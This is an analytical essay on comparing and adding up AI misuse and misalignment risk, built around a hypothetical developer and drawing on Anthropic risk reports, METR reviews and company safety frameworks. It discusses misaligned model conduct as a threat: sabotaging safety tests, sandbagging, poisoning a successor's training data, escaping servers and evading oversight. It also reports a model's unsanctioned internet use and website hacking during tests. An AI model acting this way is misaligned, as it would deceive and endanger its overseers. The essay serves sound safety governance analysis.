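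Because *T* limits an increase, a developer could count misalignment against the same limit after converting the misalignment probability into expected harm. This conversion can change which threat looks larger. A 0.03% yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion comes to $0.3 billion of expected harm, less than 1% of the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculate for public access. The misalignment catastrophe would have to cost about $226 trillion for the two to be equal. But most of the $67.9 billion comes from crimes far smaller than a catastrophe, so a developer with a budget for catastrophes should leave ordinary crime out of the sum.

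### Automated research and the speed of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress, rather than expected harm, for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it causes progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Expected harm is hard to calculate for AI of this kind because it has no single route to harm and there is no precedent from which to estimate probabilities. By speeding up progress, it could make misuse more dangerous before defences catch up, and it could make new models harder to understand and control.

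They derived this from the policies of three companies. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate, which they take to last a year. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't include a number. If "several" means three, Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds imply the same amount of extra progress. Doubling the rate for a year adds one year's worth of progress, and so does adding four times the normal rate for three months.

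The measure of speed is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, which was 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. This ratio is below the threshold.

The trend is also a baseline, and Anterola and colleagues insist on fixing it at a past period. If the trend were continually updated with the latest models, it would rise with progress, so a steady acceleration might never cross the threshold. Comparing each new model's misuse risk with the previous model's hides accumulated risk in the same way.

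Larkfield can't add "2.7 times" to its sum because the figure is a ratio of speeds. Multiplying it by the trend gives index points a year, not a probability or an amount of harm. A regulator would have to apply the speed threshold as a separate test alongside the budget.

Faster research would still affect the budget, because it would raise later estimates of both misuse and misalignment. At five times the usual speed, three months would bring 15 months' worth of progress, so a yearly estimate made in January could be badly out of date by April. If Larkfield also entered a separate harm figure for automated research, it would risk counting the same consequences twice.

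### Comparing one risk model with another

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's procedure with a method that several of them developed earlier. The earlier method represents attackers, AI capabilities and defences in one Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. It then estimates the probability that a threat crosses a set level of risk. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but only to combine the estimates within particular attack scenarios.

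Jackson and colleagues, whose team includes people who worked on each method, argue that different questions need different models, and they do not name one method as the best. A developer choosing a safeguard needs a detailed account of how an attack unfolds, while a developer applying a limit needs a model that gives a clear estimate of the risk near that limit.

In its basic form, a large network can't represent feedback, such as defenders adapting to attackers, who then change tactics. It can also require many estimates, since an event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, has 1,024 combinations to consider.

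Most current risk models treat their factors as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But ten factors form 45 pairs, and estimating the dependence between each pair could add more uncertainty than it removes.

They recommend running several models and comparing the results, or averaging them with more weight on the better predictors, as weather forecasters do. If the models agree, we can be somewhat more confident in the result, though less so if they all share a baseline, because an error in the baseline would affect all of them. Where the models disagree, the differences show which assumptions matter most.

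Two models that disagree about yearly damage may still rank safeguards in the same order. That is enough for choosing between safeguards, but not for checking a total against a budget. If Larkfield's misuse figure is 0.02 percentage points under one model and 0.09 under another, adding the 0.03% misalignment probability gives a total of 0.05% or 0.12%, and only the first is within the 0.1% limit.

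Workshop participants suggested that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk, because every model covers only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can help a developer decide which danger to work on first, but showing that risk is below a limit requires an upper bound. Loss of control is especially hard to cover because it has no historical cases and no standard list of steps like the one analysts use for cyberattacks. If Larkfield's biosecurity staff report a lower bound and its alignment staff report a cautious upper bound, the sum is neither a lower nor an upper bound on total risk, so each team needs to state which kind it is reporting.

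## How risk reports rate misalignment beside misuse

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its own models might act against its intentions. These are the nearest real counterpart to the figure that Larkfield's alignment staff enter, although Anthropic rates the risk in words instead of numbers. It is largely rating a change in the odds of some later catastrophe, which needs a baseline just as misuse uplift does.

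### What "contribute to" measures

The first assessment was a practice run on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the work began. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophic outcomes. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and lacked the skill to reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it described the level of risk without arguing that the risk fell below a preset threshold.

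Contributing to a catastrophe is different from causing one. Suppose Larkfield's model secretly plants a flaw in the software that the company uses to test its next models. Nobody dies that day. The flaw makes a catastrophe more likely some years later, but the catastrophe might have happened anyway, because the tests were imperfect to begin with. Let *w* be the probability that the model commits this sabotage, *k*<sub>0</sub> the probability of a later catastrophe without the sabotage, and *k*<sub>1</sub> the probability with it. The sabotage then adds

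$$w\,(k_1 - k_0).$$

If the chance of sabotage (*w*) is 1%, and sabotage raises the chance of a catastrophe from 5% (*k*<sub>0</sub>) to 8% (*k*<sub>1</sub>), then the sabotage adds 1% × (8% − 5%) = 0.03 percentage points of risk, the same size as Larkfield's misalignment entry. An analyst who forgot the baseline would multiply 1% by 8% and enter 0.08%, which is the chance that the sabotage and the catastrophe both happen and includes catastrophes that would have happened anyway. The rule that a misalignment figure needs no subtraction applies to disasters the model carries out itself, but not to sabotage that only makes a catastrophe more likely.

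Bowman and colleagues describe several of the sabotage threats as having similar but low levels of "absolute risk". They seem to mean the size of the model's contribution. They can't mean total risk, which in the example would include the 5%.

The pilot report also describes the contribution as significant. Koessler and colleagues advise against judging significance as a ratio. By that measure, a rise from 5% to 8% looks larger than one from 40% to 43%, though both add three percentage points, so the same sabotage becomes easier to dismiss as the baseline risk rises.

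METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supported the rating, though according to Bowman and colleagues it raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. When Anthropic assessed a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time it described the risk as that of catastrophes "substantially enabled" by the model's misaligned actions, which sounds stricter than "contribute to". In the example, five of every eight catastrophes that follow the sabotage would have happened without it. The sabotage contributed to all eight by raising the odds, but it enabled only three.

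A risk report can also compare against either of two possible worlds, one in which Larkfield never built the model and one in which it built the same model and the model behaves well. The choice matters most for sandbagging, in which a model secretly works below its ability. Suppose the chance of a later catastrophe is 5% without the model, 4% if the model works honestly on safety research, and 4.6% if it holds back. Sandbagging then adds 0.6 percentage points of risk compared with the honest model, but the sandbagging model still lowers the risk by 0.4 points compared with no model.

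Larkfield's misuse figure compares the world with the model to the world without it, so the matching misalignment figure is the 0.4-point fall. The 0.6 points are a benefit the company hoped for and didn't get. A budget that leaves out the benefits of safety research should also leave out lost benefits. Otherwise, Larkfield would be penalized for failing to deliver a benefit it would have received no credit for delivering.

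### Expected harm from misaligned computations

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, sets out the misalignment risk more formally. It covers the models the company had on 15 July, including an internal one known as Model 2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report's definition of misalignment in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The definition applies to single computations inside a model and excludes honest mistakes. A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave).

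The misalignment risk is the total expected catastrophic harm that such computations cause after accounting for safeguards. Anthropic lists eight pathways to that harm, including undermining safety research, escaping from the company's servers and interfering with decisions in major governments. It treats harm by other pathways and deliberately engineered misalignment separately. The remaining misalignment falls into three types: known misalignment, which the company has reason to think exists; pervasive unknown misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs; and context-dependent unknown misalignment, which appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

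For each type, let *P* be the probability that it occurs, *H* the expected harm if it does, and *U* the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. With subscripts for known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, the risk is

$$R = P_k H_k U_k + P_p H_p U_p + P_c H_c U_c.$$

Anthropic argues for low values of these factors in a series of claims:

| Type of misalignment | Claim about probability or harm | Claim about safeguards |
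|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to mitigate catastrophic harm |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to mitigate it |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely to mitigate it |

The claims include no rating of how much harm pervasive misalignment would do if it existed, and that harm could make up most of the total. Suppose known misalignment is certain, would cause 20 expected deaths a year without safeguards, and gets past them a tenth of the time, which leaves 2 expected deaths. Context-dependent misalignment has a 2% probability, would cause 1,000 deaths, and also gets past safeguards a tenth of the time, which adds another 2. Pervasive misalignment has only a 0.1% probability, but it would cause 100,000 deaths and safeguards would fail to prevent half of them. The least likely type would then account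 for 50 of the 54 expected deaths. If it would kill a million people instead, the total would be 504.

Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Even with good measurements, Larkfield couldn't enter *R* beside a misuse probability, because *R* is an amount of harm. The biosecurity staff would have to convert the misuse probability to expected harm.

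Two of the eight pathways could lead to the same harm being counted twice. In one, a model hides backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, and in the other it poisons their training data. Suppose a Larkfield model poisons the training data of its successor, which then causes a catastrophe. The catastrophe required both models, so each model's assessment could include it in full. Larkfield would have to assign it to one model and decide whether it belongs in the budget for the year of the sabotage or the year of the catastrophe.

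### Why the misalignment rating rose

For most of a year, Anthropic's rating hardly changed.

| Date | Subject | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
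| August 2026 | Models held on 15 July | Low |

The April entry, from Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, shows that the risk can grow while the main word of the rating stays the same. A regulator adding up the ratings would miss that growth. The June entry was originally "low" in the summary of the document that accompanied the two models, but Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section. Seven weeks later, Anthropic published "low" as its considered view.

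Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a report on the model's abilities and risks) that it made the change because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz cites one evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reads the report's claims as putting the risk from the eight pathways at "very low", and thinks Anthropic then chose "low" out of caution.

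An expected value should already include doubt about whether its assumptions hold, so "caution" may be the wrong word for including it. Anthropic's argument relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.01% if the claim is true and 0.5% if it is false. With a 1% chance that it is false, the overall risk is about 0.015%. With a 10% chance, the overall risk is about 0.059%, nearly four times as high, although the 0.01% and 0.5% estimates haven't changed.

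Readers can't tell from a one-word rating such as "low" whether a developer has done this calculation. The rating might be a best guess, an average over the ways the argument could fail, or a cautious upper bound.

### What each rating compares

The August report also covers automated research, in which AI takes over developing AI, and known and novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rates the risk from automated research as low. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that this rating has stayed at "low" since February, though with less conviction, but METR's review of the February report (2026) gives the earlier rating as "very low". The blog post also says that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons rose, but no higher than "low".

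The baseline for automated research combines human performance with a trend that already includes AI's contribution. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic supports its low rating by saying that the model remains well below the company's human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research is in line with current trends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. A model whose effect is in line with this trend could therefore still be helping to double the speed of progress.

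For weapons, Anthropic's baseline depends on the question. Mowshowitz welcomes the report's coverage of both the absolute risk and the marginal risk "given everyone else exists". The absolute risk appears to mean the risk from Anthropic's models with no discount for what rivals offer, while the marginal risk is measured against the world as it is now. Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. How scarce that expertise is depends on the baseline, because a rival's model could already have made the same knowledge easy to get.

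The rating for weapons also assumes that the safeguards work. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026 in which the filters did not cover conversations with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. The blog post links the gap to a retroactive change in the rating for known weapons.

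A similar gap could push Larkfield over its limit. Its model would add 0.20 percentage points of biological risk without filters and adds 0.04 with them. If the filters miss a tenth of users, and those users are as dangerous as the rest, the misuse figure rises to 0.056 points. With the 0.03% for misalignment, the total is still within the 0.1% budget. If the filters miss a fifth of users, the misuse figure rises to 0.072 points and the total is slightly over budget. The real effect could be much smaller, because contractors are probably less likely than the public to include terrorists.

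The word "low" therefore measures a different quantity for each risk. For misalignment, it means expected harm, including some allowance for doubt about the argument. For weapons, it means what attackers could still gain despite the filters. For automated research, it means the danger from faster progress, such as a sudden shift of power between countries or a loss of human control. Larkfield could use one word for all three if it first defined the word as a range in a common unit, such as the yearly probability of at least 10,000 deaths.

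### Adding within a threat and listing between threats

In the misalignment section, Anthropic treats the total risk as the sum of the risks from the eight pathways, from other pathways and from deliberately engineered misalignment. The company rates the last of these as low, and Mowshowitz points out that this alone prevents the total from being lower than "low". That is correct for a sum of harms, which can't be smaller than its largest part. But the sum can be larger, so several low risks could add up to one that deserves a higher rating.

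The report rates each threat separately. Misalignment has its own section and overall assessment, as each threat did in Anthropic's February report, and press accounts compare the ratings one by one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) summarizes the result by saying that the risks of the most serious harms are still low. Each risk could be low even if the combined risk is not. If each of four "low" ratings stood for a yearly risk between 0.01% and 0.05%, the sum would lie between 0.04% and 0.20%. Larkfield's limit of 0.1% falls inside that range, so its regulator could not tell from the ratings alone whether the company was within the limit.

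Using the worst rating as the overall rating would not help much. If misalignment and known weapons are both rated "low", the overall rating is "low", and it stays "low" if a third threat rises to that level. A developer could use up a large part of its risk budget without changing the overall rating. A list of separate ratings at least lets the regulator see that the third threat has risen.

Some dangers are missing from the list. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks aren't one of the core threats, though he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. He also objects to limiting misalignment to intentional harm, because much of the damage in the incidents at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do. If Larkfield used Anthropic's definition, neither of its figures would include a catastrophe caused by a model's honest mistake. The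 biosecurity staff wouldn't count it because there was no malicious user, and the alignment staff wouldn't count it because there was no misaligned computation.

Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient, and that harm from pathways outside the eight is therefore low. Mowshowitz disagrees because a company that has worked on eight named dangers will be better prepared for those than for a ninth. Success against the eight is therefore weak evidence about unexpected dangers, and in a risk budget the sum over the eight pathways is closer to a lower bound than to a total.

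### What METR's reviews could check

METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. Reviewers with this access can check whether the ratings follow from the evidence in the report, but they get little independent evidence about the models, so they could miss a mistaken estimate of how often misalignment occurs.

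METR had far more information about automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its wider study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed already.

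A model can cross the threshold and still pose a low risk, because the threshold measures speed, not the chance of a catastrophe. A developer that added a large entry to its risk budget at every crossing would overstate the risk from these models, at least in METR's judgement, but if it waited for a crossing before adding anything, it would miss any risk that had built up below the threshold.

An outsider would struggle to turn METR's agreement into a number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up, and that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Two organisations can also agree that a risk is "low" while having in mind probabilities that differ by a factor of ten, such as 0.02% and 0.2%, which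 fall on either side of a 0.1% limit.

The agreement also covers only the models that Anthropic held on 15 July, while a yearly budget has to cover every model the company uses during the year.

### When remaining misalignment is acceptable

Even an exact figure for misalignment would leave open how much of it people should tolerate. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for autonomous robots that keep learning after release. It argues that complete alignment is impossible because people disagree about who may choose a robot's values and which values to include, those values change over time, and designers may be unable to encode them fully. It also argues that making a robot as aligned as possible isn't enough, because even a closely aligned robot may learn to do something unacceptable.

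They conclude that misalignment is acceptable when the harm that could still occur after all precautions is limited and justified, and when the risk assessment remains open to revision. They compare this to building a playground. Children will sometimes fall, so the builder avoids great heights, hard ground and sharp edges, which makes accidents rare and minor while keeping the playground fun.

van Lier and colleagues don't say whether the limit applies to a total or to an increase, but the playground suggests an answer. The builder limits falls from this playground's equipment. Nobody subtracts the falls that children would have had at another playground nearby, and a town full of concrete playgrounds doesn't make concrete acceptable in a new one. The limit therefore applies to everything the system itself does, with no discount for rivals. As with a catastrophe that Larkfield's model causes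 directly, the same figure is also the increase over a world without the system.

The answer changes if the town counts all injuries to children. Without the playground, some children would have climbed trees or played in the road, so building it could raise or lower the total, and the builder would need a baseline to find out which. Sabotage that contributes to a later catastrophe is more like this second case. Limiting the model's misaligned actions would not by itself limit the change in the odds of catastrophe, because a single act can shift those odds by a little or a lot.

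A risk limit for each system wouldn't cap the total risk, just as a limit for each developer doesn't. Van Lier and colleagues tie acceptability to what society can accept, so a regulator could reasonably apply their test to all robots together, but it would have to set a separate limit for their combined risk.

Requiring a risk to be justified allows it to be compared with alternatives. A town accepts some falls because children enjoy the playground, but those falls would be harder to justify if a safer design were just as enjoyable. A 0.03% risk could likewise be within Larkfield's limit but still be unjustified if a cheap repair would halve it. The risk budget can't show this because it only compares the total risk with a ceiling.

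The third requirement follows from how little designers know. van Lier and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from unknowns, which designers can imagine but can't assign a probability to, such as what a robot will learn and where people will use it. On this view, a developer should expect to change a misalignment probability calculated before release, as Anthropic did with its own rating in August.

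A developer that learns its misalignment risk is 0.08% instead of 0.03% should update the estimate in its budget, but it could also raise the budget's limit so that the new total doesn't exceed it. Mowshowitz sees a similar danger in changes to the thresholds that trigger a company's safeguards. He accepts that a company may loosen a rule when it has good evidence, but wants the bar for doing so to be much higher than it is now, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

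## What company policies and laws take as the baseline

Anthropic's risk reports follow rules that the company wrote for itself, and other developers have published similar policies. California, New York and the European Union have added legal tests. Most of these policies and laws call for a comparison, but few specify the baseline. One company uses different baselines for two steps of the same decision.

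### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic explained that the old policy had aimed for acceptable absolute risk regardless of what other developers did, while the danger to society depends on all of them. It argued that if one company paused while the rest continued with weak safeguards, the rest would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

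The old policy was less strict than this account implies. Under an exception in version 2.2, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. The first version, from 2023, had allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Anthropic added the broader exception in October 2024, so it had been willing to use a present-world baseline for more than a year before the rewrite.

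Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standards for weapons and sabotage are among the industry recommendations. Anthropic expects to meet the standards for sabotage and for known types of weapon, but doesn't guarantee it.

The firmer commitment is to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the absolute risk from each threat, meaning the risk that remains after mitigation, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. It must also include an overall risk assessment, but the policy covers this in one sentence and gives no method for combining the threats. Anthropic (2026) says in a public log of its policy versions that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the overall ratings for each threat have so far been words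 such as "low".

Extra rules apply when a comparison with rivals affects a decision. Anthropic defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that its own risks are relatively lower given those that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since a comparison with a web search wouldn't count. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an argument, its report must cover four further subjects:

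- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of continuing
- what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

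A developer could avoid these rules without meaning to. Larkfield's biosecurity staff measured their 0.04 percentage points against a world that already contains rivals' models. That figure already includes the discount for rivals, so nobody at Larkfield would need to argue for the discount separately, and nothing would prompt the board to examine it. The rules work only if the staff first estimate the risk without the discount. Anthropic's policy is a step toward this, because the company promises in it to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own marginal contribution is limited.

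### "More likely" and "higher odds"

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends arguing that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This limits the increase in likelihood, but Anthropic does not specify the baseline or put a number on "significantly".

It is also unclear whether the increase is measured per person or across everyone together. Suppose 50 million people use Larkfield's model, and each has a one-in-ten-billion chance per year of causing a biological catastrophe without it. Together they account for the 0.50% baseline. If the model raises each person's chance by 8%, that chance rises by eight in a trillion, which makes no user noticeably more dangerous. Across all users, the increase adds up to 0.04 percentage points, or 40% of Larkfield's budget.

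The standard for sabotage has a different structure. A developer should argue that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. The comparison of odds determines which acts count, and the developer then has to show that its systems won't commit any of them. In the previous section's example, a single act of sabotage raised the odds of catastrophe from 5% to 8%. Ten acts that each added 0.3 percentage points would have the same effect, but a developer could argue that none of them was substantial. For a risk budget, the developer would have to add up these small acts too.

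Only the sabotage standard contains the word "irreversibly", which Anthropic says would generally mean that nobody notices the sabotage. The standards also differ in severity, since sabotage counts if it makes a "global catastrophe" more likely, while the standard for known weapons refers to "catastrophic harm". Even if Anthropic put numbers on both standards, it would have to adjust them to a common severity before adding them.

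Anthropic's recommendations for AI that automates research use both kinds of wording. They say a developer should argue that no user will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that its models are "unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm". These requirements match Larkfield's two entries, but Anthropic lists them separately and sets no limit on the sum of the two risks.

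### What the later versions changed

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has essentially the same rules on absolute risk, the overall assessment and marginal risk, but new baselines for two of the thresholds.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" attackers make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the current text, a model crosses it if it can substitute for scarce human experts, so that a well-funded team could do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so a company can't argue that its new model falls below the threshold because a rival's 2026 model already offers the same help.

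However, the same threshold refers to expertise that is "currently" the main barrier to such weapons. If a rival's model removed that barrier last month, expertise is no longer the main barrier today, though it still would be with 2023 technology. The footnote also applies only to the threshold. Once a model crosses it, the developer should show that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but the policy doesn't give a baseline year for that comparison.

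The other changed baseline concerns automated research. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross it. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, to twice the rate Anthropic would expect and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause, and further acceleration must be likely.

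In the notes to version 3.4, Anthropic considers a case where overall progress is steady but would be much slower without AI. For example, progress on some index might stay at its long-run rate of 16 points a year with AI but fall to 6 without it. AI would then be making progress more than two and a half times as fast, but Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might continue. The acceleration test therefore uses past progress as its baseline, whereas the misuse standards use a hypothetical version of the present.

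### OpenAI's two baselines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That is close to a no-AI baseline, since ChatGPT did not yet exist. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is OpenAI's own researchers in 2024.

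OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without advanced AI. The condition takes scale, cost and type of attacker into account, so an old kind of attack can qualify if AI makes it much cheaper or puts it within reach of amateurs.

The safeguards can depend on a different baseline, which is what other developers have released. Under a clause that Williams and colleagues quote, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the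 claim that they are.

OpenAI could thus use a 2021 baseline to decide that a model is dangerous, then a present-day baseline to decide how well to protect it. In the earlier example of firms A and B, A's model added 0.3 points of misuse risk compared with a world without AI and 0.1 points compared with the present world. Under rules like OpenAI's, A would need strong safeguards because of the 0.3-point increase, but could then cite the 0.1-point increase to justify weakening them.

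The requirement to stay more protective than the rival may still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective, while letting through 40 times as many dangerous requests as before. The judgement about overall risk is therefore the most important condition and the hardest to check.

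Critical capabilities are those that create a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. The baseline for such a threat is close to zero, as it is for misalignment, even when a person is responsible for the attack. A developer could therefore enter the risk in its budget almost in full.

OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for misalignment. It treats a model's hiding abilities in tests, undermining safeguards and replicating without permission as subjects for research. If a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked area, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. The report could support an argument that misalignment risk is low, but OpenAI doesn't ask for a probability to add to the misuse risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group assesses the "residual risk" and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy.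 Residual risk is close to what Anthropic means by absolute risk.

OpenAI's framework may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it in August after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI still applied the framework in *Path to Astra* and announced that Astra had crossed that threshold.

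### Google DeepMind, Meta and others

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that six of them referred to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The references vary a good deal in strength.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, contained no such reference. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September. The September version still allows weaker security for a model if its capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Google DeepMind also argues that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This argument concerns what a safeguard achieves, and it could be true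 even for a model that is dangerous by any baseline.

Meta's February 2025 framework depends most heavily on the comparison. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies offer equally capable models, an attacker could use either, so neither is critical. Read literally, the test also excludes a model that raises the chance of an attack from 1% to 50%, since the attack might have occurred without it. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

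Microsoft considers a model's "marginal capability uplift" over existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon looks for "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. Williams and colleagues count Amazon among the companies whose baseline includes other companies' models, because existing tools might include them, but Amazon's framework contains little about them.

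### Why companies compare themselves with rivals

The companies have a reasonable case. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model raises the baseline risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Suppose a filter would cost Larkfield $20 million a year and remove only 0.005 percentage points of risk, because most attackers would switch to a rival's model. If the same money could halve the 0.03% misalignment risk, Larkfield would do more good by spending it there.

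Competition is another likely motive, although it appears in none of the frameworks. Safeguards cost money and delay releases, so a company that maintains them may lose customers to one that doesn't. Williams and colleagues mention that safeguards also have advantages for a company, since a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and strong safeguards leave it better prepared for future regulation.

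Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a broader comparison in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a careful company can leave the world in less danger from AI than if the company had never existed, because rivals copy its methods and compete for the staff it attracts. The baseline is a world without the company, so the comparison includes its influence on others as well as its models. Amodei concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field. A complete calculation would include both effects, but they are very hard to measure, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

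Some people who want strict policies also see merit in Anthropic's change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, which also published the brief by Williams and colleagues, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea of these policies with the evaluator METR in 2023, describes an original goal of making companies act urgently. If a company has decided that it can't safely train a more capable model without certain protections, it has a reason to get them ready in time. Letting a company that falls behind on protections point to a rival that is further behind may weaken that pressure.

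A company can still be stricter than its policy requires. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy made clear that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development itself infeasible and undesirable.

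### Three steps before lowering a safeguard

A company has to establish three things to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival. Williams and colleagues explain why each is difficult to establish, and note that the frameworks don't describe how companies would establish them.

The company must first show that the rival's model is as dangerous as it seems. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stronger protections while still unsure whether its own model needed them. A company judging a rival's model knows less and may have to rely on the rival's announcements, which can exaggerate performance or report tests that aren't comparable. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards for no good reason.

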